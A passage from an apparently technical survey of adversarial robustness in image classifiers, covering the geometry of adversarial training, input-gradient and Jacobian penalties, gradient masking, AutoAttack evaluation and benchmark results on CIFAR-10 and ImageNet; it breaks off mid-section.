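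No other region does better. Let p be the total length of the part of the pocket where class-1 points are safe from attack. Everything within ε of that part must have label 1, so every class-0 point within 2ε of it is either misclassified or open to attack. If p is greater than zero, these class-0 points cover a length of at least p + 4ε. The unprotected class-1 points add 2(0.5 − p), so the total is at least 1 + 4ε − p. This bound is smallest when the whole pocket is safe, at p = 0.5.

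The exact pocket and the widened pocket both have two boundary points, so their unweighted perimeters are equal. Widening reduces the weighted perimeter from 6 to 2 because it moves the boundary to where there are no class-1 points to attack. A boundary can therefore become "shorter" by moving to where less data is exposed.

As ε rises, the labelled region grows, then disappears all at once. By the same calculation, a pocket of width w in which class 1 has density d > 1 remains as long as (d − 1)w > 4ε. Adversarial training therefore removes narrow pockets first, along with those where class 1 only slightly outnumbers class 0. With d = 5, the pocket in the example would remain until ε = 0.5.

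Bungert and colleagues show that training on randomly perturbed inputs, unlike adversarial training, amounts to ordinary training on a blurred data distribution, with no perimeter term. If the noise is uniform between −ε and ε, the blurred class-1 density at the edges of the original pocket is 1, the same as the class-0 density. The boundary therefore stays where it was, and the pocket disappears only when ε reaches 0.5, four times the threshold for adversarial training.

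The penalty is again a perimeter if the attacker receives one random perturbation and can either use it or leave the input unchanged. It then averages over random perturbations instead of taking the worst one.

### An exact convex version

Searching over regions is hard, because the average of two yes/no classifiers is not a yes/no classifier. Bungert and colleagues replace the region by a function u that takes any value between 0 and 1, and the perimeter by a nonlocal total variation:

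$$\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(u)=\frac1\varepsilon\int\Big(\sup_{B_\varepsilon(x)}u-u(x)\Big)d\rho_0(x)+\frac1\varepsilon\int\Big(u(x)-\inf_{B_\varepsilon(x)}u\Big)d\rho_1(x)$$

Here B_ε(x) is the set of points closer than ε to x. The formula measures how far an attacker can raise u at each class-0 point and lower it at each class-1 point. For a smooth function with slope s, both changes are about εs, so dividing by ε gives the slope, as in ordinary total variation. For a function that jumps by h, every point within ε on the relevant side contributes a change of h, so the nonlocal version counts jumps, unlike the gradient penalty.

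The relaxed problem is

$$\min_{0\le u\le 1}\ \mathbb{E}\,|u(x)-y|+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(u)$$

This problem is convex, so every local minimum is a global one. Allowing intermediate values doesn't lower the minimum either, because of the coarea formula, which recovers the total variation from the perimeters of the regions where u is at least t:

$$\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(u)=\int_0^1 \mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(\{u\ge t\})\,dt$$

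The first term of the objective splits in the same way, so the whole objective is the average of the adversarial risk of the region {u ≥ t} over thresholds t from 0 to 1. An average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it, so no function u can achieve a lower objective than the best region. If u attains the minimum, the region {u ≥ t} gives an optimal yes/no classifier for almost every t.

In the pocket example, let u equal c on the widened pocket and 0 elsewhere. The objective is c(0.5 + 4ε) + (1 − c) × 1.0, a weighted average of the values for keeping the pocket and deleting it. At ε = 0.1, the objective is lowest when c = 1. At the switching value, ε = 0.125, it is 1.0 for every c, and thresholding u at any level gives one of the two optimal regions.

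The averaging argument also applies to functions that are not optimal. For any u, whether or not it comes from a neural network, some threshold gives a yes/no classifier whose adversarial risk is at most the relaxed objective of u.

### Largest, smallest and smooth solutions

Bungert and colleagues prove that a best classifier exists. This needs proof because a sequence of regions with ever lower risk might break up into ever finer stripes, so that its limit is a function with intermediate values instead of a region. The relaxed problem allows such a limit. They show that the objective at the limit is no higher than the value it approaches along the sequence, so the limit is optimal, and thresholding it gives a best classifier.

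The proof also has to deal with the fact that two regions can have different adversarial risks even when they differ only by a set of zero volume. For example, adding one isolated point to A leaves the ordinary risk of a continuous distribution unchanged but exposes every class-0 point within ε. Bungert and colleagues treat regions that differ only in this way as equivalent and show how to choose a version with the lowest adversarial risk. Existence requires technical conditions, which hold in particular for a finite set of points in ordinary space and for a distribution with a density.

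The adversarial risk may have many minimisers. One example has four data points at the corners of a square, (±ε, ±ε), with the same label at opposite corners. The discs of radius ε around the points touch but don't overlap. Any region that contains both class-1 discs and avoids both class-0 discs has zero adversarial risk. Its perimeter term is also zero, whatever shape its boundary takes between the discs, because none of the four points lies in a strip. On a finite training set, the perimeter term therefore constrains the boundary only near the data.

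The risk is submodular, so if A and B both attain the minimum risk m, the risks of their union and intersection add up to at most 2m. Neither risk can be below m, so the union and intersection are also solutions. Taking unions of more and more solutions leads to a largest solution, and taking intersections leads to a smallest one, each unique up to sets of zero volume. In the four-point example, the smallest solution consists of the two class-1 discs, and the largest is everything outside the two class-0 discs.

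Some solutions have smooth boundaries. To find one, start with an optimal region A and apply two operations from image processing. "Closing" expands A by ε and then shrinks it by ε, which fills cracks too narrow for a ball of radius ε. "Opening" shrinks A first and then expands it, which removes spikes too thin to contain such a ball. Any region between the opening and the closing is also optimal, because it leaves no more class-0 points vulnerable to attack than A does and keeps at least as many class-1 points safe. We can therefore choose a region between the two with a smoother boundary.

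For Euclidean attacks, Bungert and colleagues use this to prove that for every positive ε there is a solution whose boundary is locally the graph of a C^{1,1/3} function. This boundary has no corners, and its direction changes by at most a constant times the cube root of r between nearby points a distance r apart. Such a solution exists even if the Bayes classifier has a ragged boundary. They do not claim that the exponent 1/3 is the best possible.

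The theorem shows that a smooth solution exists, but training may find a different one. Bungert and colleagues suggest using models that tend to produce regular boundaries, though they say several points need resolving before this can become an algorithm.

### As the budget tends to zero

For a small budget, one would expect the nonlocal perimeter to become the length of the boundary weighted by the density of the data. Bungert and Stinson (2024), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, proved this for Euclidean attacks. If the densities of both classes are continuous, the limit is

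$$\mathrm{Per}(A)=\int_{\partial A}(\rho_0+\rho_1)\,ds$$

where ∂A is the boundary of A, and ρ₀ and ρ₁ now stand for the densities at each boundary point. This is a local quantity, the data-weighted total variation of a yes/no function. The corresponding result for functions with intermediate values gives a data-weighted version of ordinary total variation.

Gamma-convergence is the notion of limit suited to minimisation problems. It requires that whenever regions A_ε approach A, the limit inferior of their perimeters Per_ε(A_ε) is at least Per(A). It also requires that, for every A, some sequence of regions A_ε approaches A with Per_ε(A_ε) tending to Per(A).

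The pocket example shows why it would not be enough to fix a region and let ε shrink. The exact pocket has perimeter 6 for every small ε, but the widened pockets approach the same region and have perimeter 2. The Gamma-limit is therefore 2. At a point where the densities jump, Bungert and Stinson's formula uses the smallest of three sums:

$$\min\{\rho_0^{\mathrm{in}}+\rho_1^{\mathrm{in}},\ \ \rho_0^{\mathrm{out}}+\rho_1^{\mathrm{out}},\ \ \rho_0^{\mathrm{out}}+\rho_1^{\mathrm{in}}\}$$

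The superscripts refer to the densities just inside and just outside A. The sums at each edge of the pocket are 3, 1 and 3, so each edge contributes 1.

As ε tends to zero, the adversarially trained classifier's ordinary risk must approach the lowest possible value, but many classifiers may share that value. Bungert and Stinson show that, under an additional regularity condition, adversarial training approaches the one with the smallest weighted perimeter.

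Let A\* be the Bayes classifier with the smallest weighted perimeter, and let A_ε be the classifier with the lowest adversarial risk. The adversarial risk of A_ε is at most that of A\*, and its ordinary risk is at least that of A\*, so its nonlocal perimeter cannot be larger than that of A\*. If Per_ε(A\*) tends to Per(A\*), the limit of the A_ε cannot have a larger weighted perimeter than A\*. Suppose both classes have the same smooth density throughout a broad band, so that any boundary within it gives the same error rate. Adversarial training with a tiny budget would then tend to produce a boundary that is short and runs through the sparsest data.

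The argument works only if Per_ε(A\*) tends to Per(A\*), which can fail when the densities jump. Bungert and Stinson give an example on the interval from −2 to 2. Each class has density 2/16 between −1 and 1. Only class 0 appears to the left, with density 3/16, and only class 1 appears to the right, with density 5/16. Every threshold from −1 to 1 has an error rate of 25%. The limiting perimeter is 3/16 for a threshold at −1 and 4/16 for all the others, so −1 is the best threshold under the formula.

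However, counting the points within the attacker's reach gives a different answer. The adversarial risk is 1/4 + 4ε/16 for a threshold well inside the middle section and 1/4 + 5ε/16 for a threshold at −1. Getting a perimeter of 3/16 requires moving the threshold to −1 − ε, which adds 3ε/16 of ordinary errors and brings the risk to 1/4 + 6ε/16. Adversarial training therefore does not move the threshold to −1 in this example. The shortest-boundary rule is reliable when the densities are continuous and the boundary is smooth, but not when the boundary lies on a jump in the densities.

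### Mean curvature flow

Mean curvature flow moves a curve or surface so that its length or area decreases as quickly as possible. In the plane, each point moves towards the inside of the bend at a speed equal to the curvature. Straight stretches stay still, corners round off, and a circle of radius r shrinks faster and faster until it vanishes at time r²/2.

A rough calculation shows why adversarial training moves the decision boundary in a similar way. At a smooth Bayes boundary, the two classes are equally dense, and the difference between their densities grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary, at a rate g. Moving the boundary by a small distance s adds about gs²/2 of ordinary errors per unit of its length.

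Where the boundary has curvature κ, moving it inwards by s shortens it by κs per unit of length. If the total density is roughly constant nearby, this reduces the perimeter term by ε(ρ₀ + ρ₁)κs. The best compromise is

$$s=\frac{\varepsilon\,\kappa\,(\rho_0+\rho_1)}{g}$$

The displacement is proportional to ε and to the curvature, so ε acts like a small amount of time. The boundary moves less where g is large, since moving it there causes more errors. If the total density varies, the boundary also drifts towards sparser data.

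Adversarial training takes just one such step, because the data and their labels stay fixed. To obtain a flow, one would repeat the step many times, starting each time from the new region, and let ε tend to zero. Bungert and Stinson expected the result to be a mean curvature flow weighted by the two densities. According to Bungert and Schmitt, later work by Bungert, Laux and Stinson (2024) established a relation to mean curvature flow, using a nonlocal version of the image-denoising problem with ε as the time step. This helps explain how small budgets change a boundary, but it doesn't describe how a network's boundary moves during training, when the weights change and ε stays the same.

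### Subgradients and random walks

The relaxed problem is convex but not differentiable, because it contains a maximum over all possible attacks. Danskin's theorem gives a derivative only if each input has a unique worst attack, which Bungert and Schmitt consider too strong an assumption for most practical situations. When several attacks are equally bad, automatic differentiation still returns a direction, but it may not be a gradient.

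Convex analysis uses subgradients at such points. A subgradient is the slope of a line or plane that touches the function's graph at that point and lies on or below it everywhere else. The function |x| has a kink at 0, where every slope from −1 to 1 is a subgradient. Minimisation methods can use subgradients once we know what they are.

To find the subgradients of TV_ε, Bungert and Schmitt rewrite the maximum of u over a ball as the largest average of u under any probability distribution on that ball. A distribution attains this maximum when it puts all its mass on points where u is highest. Choosing a distribution on the ball around each input gives what they call a random walk, a rule that moves each input at random by at most ε. The total variation is then a maximum over pairs of random walks, one for each class.

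For continuous functions, every subgradient is the nonlocal divergence of a pair of random walks that attains this maximum. Up to a factor of ε, the subgradient at a point is the class-0 data the walks bring there minus the class-0 data they take away, minus the same difference for class 1.

In the subgradient of the full objective, the ordinary loss contributes the class-0 data minus the class-1 data at their original positions. This cancels the data that leaves those positions, so the subgradient is the class-0 data minus the class-1 data at their attacked positions. A step against it lowers u where the class-0 attacks land and raises u where the class-1 attacks land, which is what training on adversarial examples is meant to do. When several attacks tie for strongest, any of them gives a valid subgradient, but a step against it may still raise the objective.

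A yes/no classifier jumps between two values, so the theory also needs to cover bounded functions that may be discontinuous. Bungert and Schmitt describe the subgradients for these functions only as limits, and some of these subgradients are not ordinary functions. They conjecture that a description in terms of generalised random walks also holds in this case.

These results could lead to a different training algorithm. Total variation denoising has the same structure, and primal-dual methods solve it by alternating between two easier updates, one to the image and one to an auxiliary vector field. For adversarial training, the two updates would be to the classifier and to the random walks, so the attacks would be distributions that persist from step to step. Bungert and Schmitt leave this algorithm to future work and report no experiments. Any convergence guarantee would initially apply to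 the convex problem in u, since the objective is generally not convex in a neural network's weights.

### More classes, other losses and neural networks

The theory so far assumes two classes, the 0-1 loss, and a free choice among all measurable classifiers, meaning essentially any region one could describe. Some results do not need all three assumptions.

The counting argument extends easily to more classes. A correctly classified point becomes an error under attack if it is less than ε from the edge of its class's region, so the adversarial risk is still the ordinary risk plus the data in strips along the boundaries. The convex theory, which describes the classifier by a single function u and its thresholds, doesn't carry over directly. Bungert and Schmitt credit García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2024) with proving that solutions exist in the multiclass case. Related work treats the problem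 as optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible.

Changing the loss causes more trouble. Bungert and colleagues still subtract the ordinary loss from the attacked loss and call the remainder a total variation, but for cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, this remainder resembles the nonlocal total variation of log u instead of u. If an attack lowers the predicted probability of the correct class by 0.1, the loss |u − y| rises by 0.1 whatever the starting probability. Cross-entropy rises by 0.12 when the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.8, and by 0.69 when it falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

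The coarea formula relies on equal changes in the classifier's output being penalised equally, so the averaging over thresholds fails for cross-entropy. Bungert and colleagues therefore warn that the relaxed problem and the yes/no problem may have different minima. Bungert and Schmitt cite a 2025 master's thesis by Siethoff for the existence of solutions under general losses, but existence alone does not restore the geometric interpretation. The perimeter identity describes a network's robust error rate exactly, but it does not describe the loss that training minimises, which is usually cross-entropy.

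The assumption that the classifier is unrestricted matters less for the identity than for the other theorems, because the identity holds for any region, including one that a neural network defines by thresholding its score. However, a given network may be unable to represent the smooth or shortest-boundary solution, and training may not find the best classifier that the network can represent. Bungert and Schmitt point to 2026 work by Lunk, Krasnopolsky, Garreau and Bungert that studies small budgets for parametrised families of continuous functions, which is closer to how people train networks.

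## Penalising the average input gradient instead of training on attacks

To first order, one-step adversarial training is ordinary training plus a penalty on the average size of the input gradient. One can therefore skip the attacks and add the penalty to the loss directly:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(x)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_*\big]$$

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty and acts as the perturbation budget. The main advantage of the penalty is that it is faster than training with PGD, which runs the network forwards and backwards several times for every image. Its main risk is that it controls the slope only at the training images, while an attacker can exploit a steep rise anywhere within the budget.

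### Differentiating twice

A training step with a gradient penalty has four stages:

1. Run the network on a batch of images and compute the loss.
2. Differentiate the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the input gradient g of each image.
3. Take the norm of g, multiply it by λ and add the result to the loss.
4. Differentiate this sum with respect to the weights and update them.

The last stage is unusual because the input gradient is already a derivative and depends on the weights, so the software has to differentiate through the whole calculation of stage 2. This technique is called double backpropagation. Drucker and LeCun used it in 1991 to make networks more accurate on new data, two decades before the term "adversarial examples" appeared.

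Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, counted the passes through the network that each method needs per batch. Ordinary training takes two (one forwards, one backwards), double backpropagation takes five, and adversarial training with three PGD steps takes eight. Their timings for a large image classifier are nearly proportional to these counts, at 0.75, 1.85 and 2.94 seconds per batch. Each further PGD step adds two passes, so seven-step PGD would need sixteen.

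### The finite-difference estimate

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, avoid the second differentiation. They compute g once, scale it to length 1 to get a direction d, and measure how much the loss rises over a short step h in that direction:

$$\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_2\;\approx\;\frac{L(x+hd)-L(x)}{h}$$

The method treats the direction d as a constant when updating the weights, so ordinary backpropagation is enough. This doesn't distort the update to first order. Because d has a fixed length, any small change in it is perpendicular to d, and therefore to the gradient g, which is parallel to d, so d·g stays the same. For ℓ∞ attacks, the method replaces d with the signs of g divided by √N, where N is the number of pixel values. The estimate is then the ℓ1 norm of g divided by √N, a constant factor that λ can absorb.

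In the earlier logistic example, with weights (3, −4) and a score of 1, the true slope is 1.34, while the estimate is 1.37 with h = 0.01 and 1.61 with h = 0.1. The excess comes from curvature. Finlay and Oberman consider it a benefit, because penalising the estimate also discourages upward curvature in the loss near the image.

The estimate is closely related to one-step adversarial training. If λ = h, adding λ times the estimate to L(x) gives exactly L(x + hd), the loss after a one-step ℓ2 attack with budget h. However, the penalty method also allows λ to be much larger than h, so training can penalise the slope heavily while measuring it over a step short enough for the loss to be nearly linear.

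Finlay and Oberman found finite differences about 10% faster than double backpropagation on MNIST-sized networks and about 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) avoids the input derivative and needs one forward and one backward pass for each gradient computation. But its expansion describes the network only on a single linear piece around the input, whereas PGD can cross into neighbouring pieces.

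### The norm or its square

The first-order formula for adversarial training contains the norm of the gradient, but Finlay and Oberman penalise its square. The two penalties correspond to different attackers. With a fixed budget, the attacker moves as far as the budget allows and gains ε‖g‖\*. Suppose instead that the attacker may go any distance r but pays a cost of r²/(2δ). To first order, the net gain is

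$$r\,\|g\|_*-\frac{r^2}{2\delta}$$

This is largest at r = δ‖g‖\*, where it equals (δ/2)‖g‖\*². If the loss has curvature up to C and δ is less than 1/C, the gain is at most (δ/2)‖g‖\*²/(1 − δC). Finlay and Oberman prefer this attacker because a fixed budget excludes adversarial examples just outside it.

Squaring the gradient sizes before averaging them, a form of Tikhonov regularisation, makes training concentrate more on the images with the largest gradients. For example, gradients of size 1 and 3 have the same average as two gradients of size 2, but their average square is 5 instead of 4.

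### The gradient of the loss or of every score

A network with K classes has K scores z₁, …, z_K. Their input gradients form the rows of a matrix, the Jacobian J. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss combines these rows:

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k-y_k)\,\nabla_x z_k$$

where p_k is the predicted probability of class k, and y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. As in the logistic example, confident correct predictions bring every factor p_k − y_k close to zero, however steep the scores are.

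Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalise the Jacobian itself through its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the scores were exactly linear, the distance from an image to the boundary between classes a and b would be |z_a − z_b| divided by the length of ∇z_a − ∇z_b. That length is at most √2 times the Frobenius norm, so to first order any successful ℓ2 perturbation has a length of at least

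$$\frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt2\,\|J(x)\|_F}$$

*Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (Wu and Li, 2024) shows that adding an ℓ2 Jacobian penalty to the ordinary loss gives an approximate upper bound on the loss under ℓ2 attacks, and that adding an ℓ1 penalty gives one for ℓ∞ attacks.

Computing the exact Frobenius norm takes one backward pass per class, which is hopeless for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, estimate it with a random unit vector v. They differentiate the single number v·z and use the identity

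$$\|J\|_F^2=K\;\mathbb{E}_v\big[\|vJ\|_2^2\big]$$

The identity holds because a random direction captures, on average, 1/K of the total. With batches of 100 images, using one random vector per image produced almost the same network as the exact calculation. Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual on MNIST and up to about twice as long on CIFAR-10. The penalty reduced the average Jacobian norm on MNIST from 32.9 to 1.1, while clean accuracy stayed at about 99%. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) had reported that a random projection loses no accuracy, and that penalising the scores works somewhat better than penalising the probabilities.

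Jakubovitz and Giryes applied their Jacobian penalty in a second phase of training, after the network had reached high accuracy. They measured robustness with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the decision boundaries as flat and steps towards the nearest one. On CIFAR-10, the average perturbation needed to change the network's prediction was 1.21% of the image's length for an undefended network, 1.43% with a penalty on the loss gradient and 3.42% with the Jacobian penalty, which did not reduce accuracy on clean images.

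The Jacobian penalty also beat adversarial training, but that comparison is weak evidence. The adversarially trained network scored 1.23%, hardly better than no defence. The comparison also used only DeepFool, FGSM and an attack that changes one influential pixel at a time, all of which depend on the network's gradients.

### What a small gradient guarantees

Finlay and Oberman derived two lower bounds on the size of the perturbation needed to fool a network on a given image. One uses the Lipschitz constant M of the classification margin. If a correctly classified image has margin m, the margin cannot fall to zero within a distance of m/M. This bound is usually poor because M depends on where the margin is steepest anywhere in the input space.

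The second bound uses the slope at the image itself. Let G be the dual norm of the margin's gradient there, and let ω(ε) be the largest amount by which the margin can fall below its linear approximation, for any image and any perturbation of size up to ε. No perturbation within ε can change the answer if

$$m-\omega(\varepsilon)\;\ge\;\varepsilon\,G$$

For one CIFAR-10 network trained with the penalty, Finlay and Oberman measured an average slope of 0.35 and a maximum of 1.33 under the ℓ2 norm, with ω(1) about 0.05. For an image with a margin of 0.5 and a slope of 0.35, the second bound guarantees safety up to a distance of at least 1, because the margin minus ω(1) is 0.45, which exceeds the slope. The first bound guarantees safety only up to 0.5/1.33 = 0.38. For the undefended network, ω(0.5) is 1.80, which is larger than the margin, so the second bound gives no guarantee at a distance of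 0.5.

A small gradient is therefore only one of three requirements for robustness. The margin must also be large, because halving all the scores halves both the slope and the margin and leaves every decision unchanged. The loss must also stay close to its linear approximation throughout the perturbation budget, and a penalty measured only at the image doesn't enforce this.

These numbers are not certificates, because no one can compute M or ω exactly for a network of this size. Finlay and Oberman estimated them from samples, and the estimates sometimes fail. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the second bound implied that their most strongly penalised network would classify at least 44.7% of test images correctly under any attack, but attacks reduced its accuracy to 41.3%.

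### How a small gradient can hide a steep rise

If the loss is a staircase of tiny steps, its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The penalty is then zero and PGD has no direction to follow, even from a random starting point, but the loss can still increase a lot within the allowed perturbation. This is called gradient masking, where the network looks robust because gradient-based attacks have no useful gradient to follow.

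Real networks are rarely exact staircases, but many use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network's scores are linear on each of a huge number of small regions, and the slope can change abruptly from one region to the next. The loss can rise rapidly a short distance from an image where the gradient is small, as Finlay and Oberman point out.

Very confident predictions can also mask the gradient. Multiplying the scores in the logistic example by 200 doesn't move the decision boundary, so an ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.2 still reaches it. But the factor in front of the loss gradient falls from 0.27 to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero.

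In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found gradient masking in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every entry of its loss gradient was zero, and PGD was ineffective until they divided the scores by a constant. A penalty on the loss gradient can encourage this kind of masking, since the penalty shrinks as the model becomes more confident. A Jacobian penalty discourages it, because scaling up the scores also scales up the Jacobian.

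Gradient masking can affect a few images even in an undefended network. Rodríguez-Muñoz and his co-authors attacked a standard ImageNet classifier with ten-step PGD, and the attack failed on 0.25% of the images. The average ℓ1 gradient norm was 0.030 on those images and 3,021 on the rest. A stronger set of attacks fooled the network on every image, so PGD probably failed because it lacked a usable gradient.

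Gradient masking was widespread among early defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, lists the usual mechanisms: operations that make the gradient wrong or non-existent, randomness that scrambles it, and long chains of computation that make it explode or vanish.

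### Tests that expose masking

An attacker who can use the network's gradients (white-box) should do at least as well as one who can only query it (black-box). *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) therefore treats black-box attacks succeeding where white-box attacks fail as a strong sign of masking. Researchers often check a list of five such signs, but *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns that the list misses some cases, so passing it is not conclusive.

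AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, is the usual test. It combines four attacks, and an image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network withstands all of them:

- A version of PGD with momentum raises the cross-entropy loss. It begins with steps twice the size of the budget, halves them when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far.
- The same algorithm also attacks a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.
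- FAB, a white-box attack, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer.
- Square Attack makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients at all.

The basic form of the scale-free loss subtracts the correct class's score from the highest wrong score, then divides the result by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 5, 4 and 1, with the first class correct, the loss is (4 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.25. Multiplying all the scores by 200 doesn't change the loss, so the trick in the logistic example no longer works.

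Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models it was lower by more than ten points. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. Even PGD with 50 steps can greatly overestimate robustness. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a one-step training method with 51.31% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack.

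### The 2019 experiments

Finlay and Oberman published before AutoAttack existed, but they knew researchers distrusted defences based on small gradients. They attacked 1,000 images per dataset in four ways and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. They used PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses the margin instead of cross-entropy, the Boundary attack, which needs no gradients, and the LogBarrier attack, which searches beyond the image's immediate neighbourhood. PGD found the smallest perturbation for most images, but the others did better on a significant share.

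Their CIFAR-10 results for ℓ∞ attacks, expressed as accuracy, were:

| Training method | Clean | Robust at 2/255 | Robust at 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Seven-step PGD, ε = 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
| Seven-step PGD, ε = 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |
| Squared ℓ1 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| Squared ℓ1 penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |

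Finlay and Oberman describe adversarial training as slightly better, by about five points, but say it takes more than twice as long. At 2/255, the best penalised network is less than two points behind, but at 8/255 it is nearly 13 points behind the network trained at 8/255. The five-point figure fits only the comparison with the network trained at 2/255.

On average, ℓ2 attacks needed a slightly larger perturbation to fool the most strongly penalised network than to fool the adversarially trained one (0.81 against 0.74). But the adversarially trained network had been trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and its clean accuracy was four points higher.

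They also trained ImageNet networks in about 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards. They put the extra training time at 50% in their introduction, but their own figures, 20.3 hours without the penalty and 32.6 to 33.9 with it, give 61% to 67%. They measured top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the five highest scores. With λ = 1, clean accuracy fell from 93.1% to 89.7%, while robust accuracy rose from 9.8% to 47.2% at 2/255 but was only 4.1% at 8/255.

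They used the ℓ2 penalty on ImageNet, which doesn't match these ℓ∞ attacks. Under ℓ2 attacks, the average perturbation needed to fool the network rose from 0.55 to 1.75. They had no adversarially trained ImageNet network to compare with, because multi-step training would have taken too long. The experiment therefore showed that a gradient penalty was fast enough to use at this scale, but not that it could match adversarial training there.

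### Smooth activations

Rodríguez-Muñoz and his co-authors made that comparison five years later. They trained a Swin Transformer, a modern image classifier, with double backpropagation and the plain ℓ1 norm. The weight on the penalty, relative to the loss, was 1.5 times what the first-order formula gives for a budget of 4/255. Under AutoAttack, the ImageNet results were:

| Training method | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
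|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Three-step PGD, ε = 4/255 | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At a perturbation budget of 4/255, the usual one for ImageNet, training with the gradient penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training in about 63% of the computing time, without using any attacked images. The accuracy gap is smaller at lower budgets, though it might have been larger if adversarial training had used those budgets.

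They attribute the improvement over earlier work mainly to the activation function. Swin uses GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU without its kink. To isolate the effect, they took a ResNet-50, an older network that uses ReLU, swapped in smooth activations and trained each version in both ways. Robust accuracy is again under AutoAttack at 4/255:

| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: robust | PGD: clean | PGD: robust |
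|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU (also smooth) | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GeLU raised robust accuracy by about 23 points with the gradient penalty but by only one point with adversarial training. The penalty relies on double backpropagation, which requires the derivative of the input gradient. In a ReLU network, the input gradient jumps at the border between two linear regions. The derivative doesn't capture those jumps, so a weight update meant to reduce the slope may not reduce it.

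Finlay and Oberman had obtained some robustness with ReLU networks. Their finite differences may have helped, because they compare the loss at two separate points and so reflect a change of slope between them. Rodríguez-Muñoz et al. report that even smooth networks failed to train without a low initial learning rate and an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight.

### How much of the gap remains

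The ImageNet result held up under further checks for gradient masking. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's white-box attacks raised their success rate by 0.02 points, and adding more attacks raised it by 0.08. Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network left the penalised network with 63.59% accuracy, while direct PGD reduced it to 54%. If masking were strong, the transferred perturbations would probably do more damage than the direct attack. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) gives a general reason to trust AutoAttack here, which is that masking is unlikely to inflate the score because Square Attack uses no gradients.

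Training the same Swin network with FGSM, a one-step attack, from random starting points eventually left it with 52% accuracy under FGSM but less than 10% under 100-step PGD. The penalised network showed no such collapse over 100 epochs.

The remaining gap to adversarial training appears to come from how the networks behave around the images. At the images, the two Swin networks had the same average ℓ2 gradient norm, 0.31. Along the path of an attack, the gradient norm grew in both networks, but faster in the penalised one. One would expect this, because the penalty measures the gradient only at the start of the path.

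Rodríguez-Muñoz and his co-authors also tried controlling the gradient's direction instead of its size, by training a network so that the gradients of its class scores lined up with the edges in the image. It achieved 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, well below the result with the size penalty. When they aligned only the gradients' absolute values, the network met the target with gradients that flipped sign between neighbouring pixels, and it was not robust. *DeepDefense* (2025) trains the loss gradient to point along the image, which removes the first-order effect of perturbations perpendicular to the image but doesn't protect against perturbations along it.

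On CIFAR-10 at the standard 8/255, the penalised network reached 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 42.05% for adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was eight points higher. Both networks lost about seven points between PGD and AutoAttack, so the penalised one shows no sign of extra gradient masking. However, the adversarial training baseline is weak. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports 46.95% under AutoAttack for ten-step PGD training with the same type of network. That is about seven points above the penalised network, though the comparison is rough because the two papers used different training recipes.

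## Penalising the largest gradient

The average gradient can be small even when a few gradients are very steep. Finlay and colleagues measured the loss gradient of an undefended network on the CIFAR-10 test images and found an average ℓ2 norm of 1.90 but a maximum of 85.2. Penalising the maximum targets the most vulnerable images. The maximum over all possible inputs, if it could be computed, would be the Lipschitz constant of the loss. Whether the maximum is the right quantity to penalise depends on how the attacker is allowed to use the perturbation budget.

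### Sharing out the budget

Adversarial training assumes that the attacker can move every image by up to ε. Distributionally robust optimisation allows for other attackers too. It trains the model on the worst data distribution within a distance r of the observed one:

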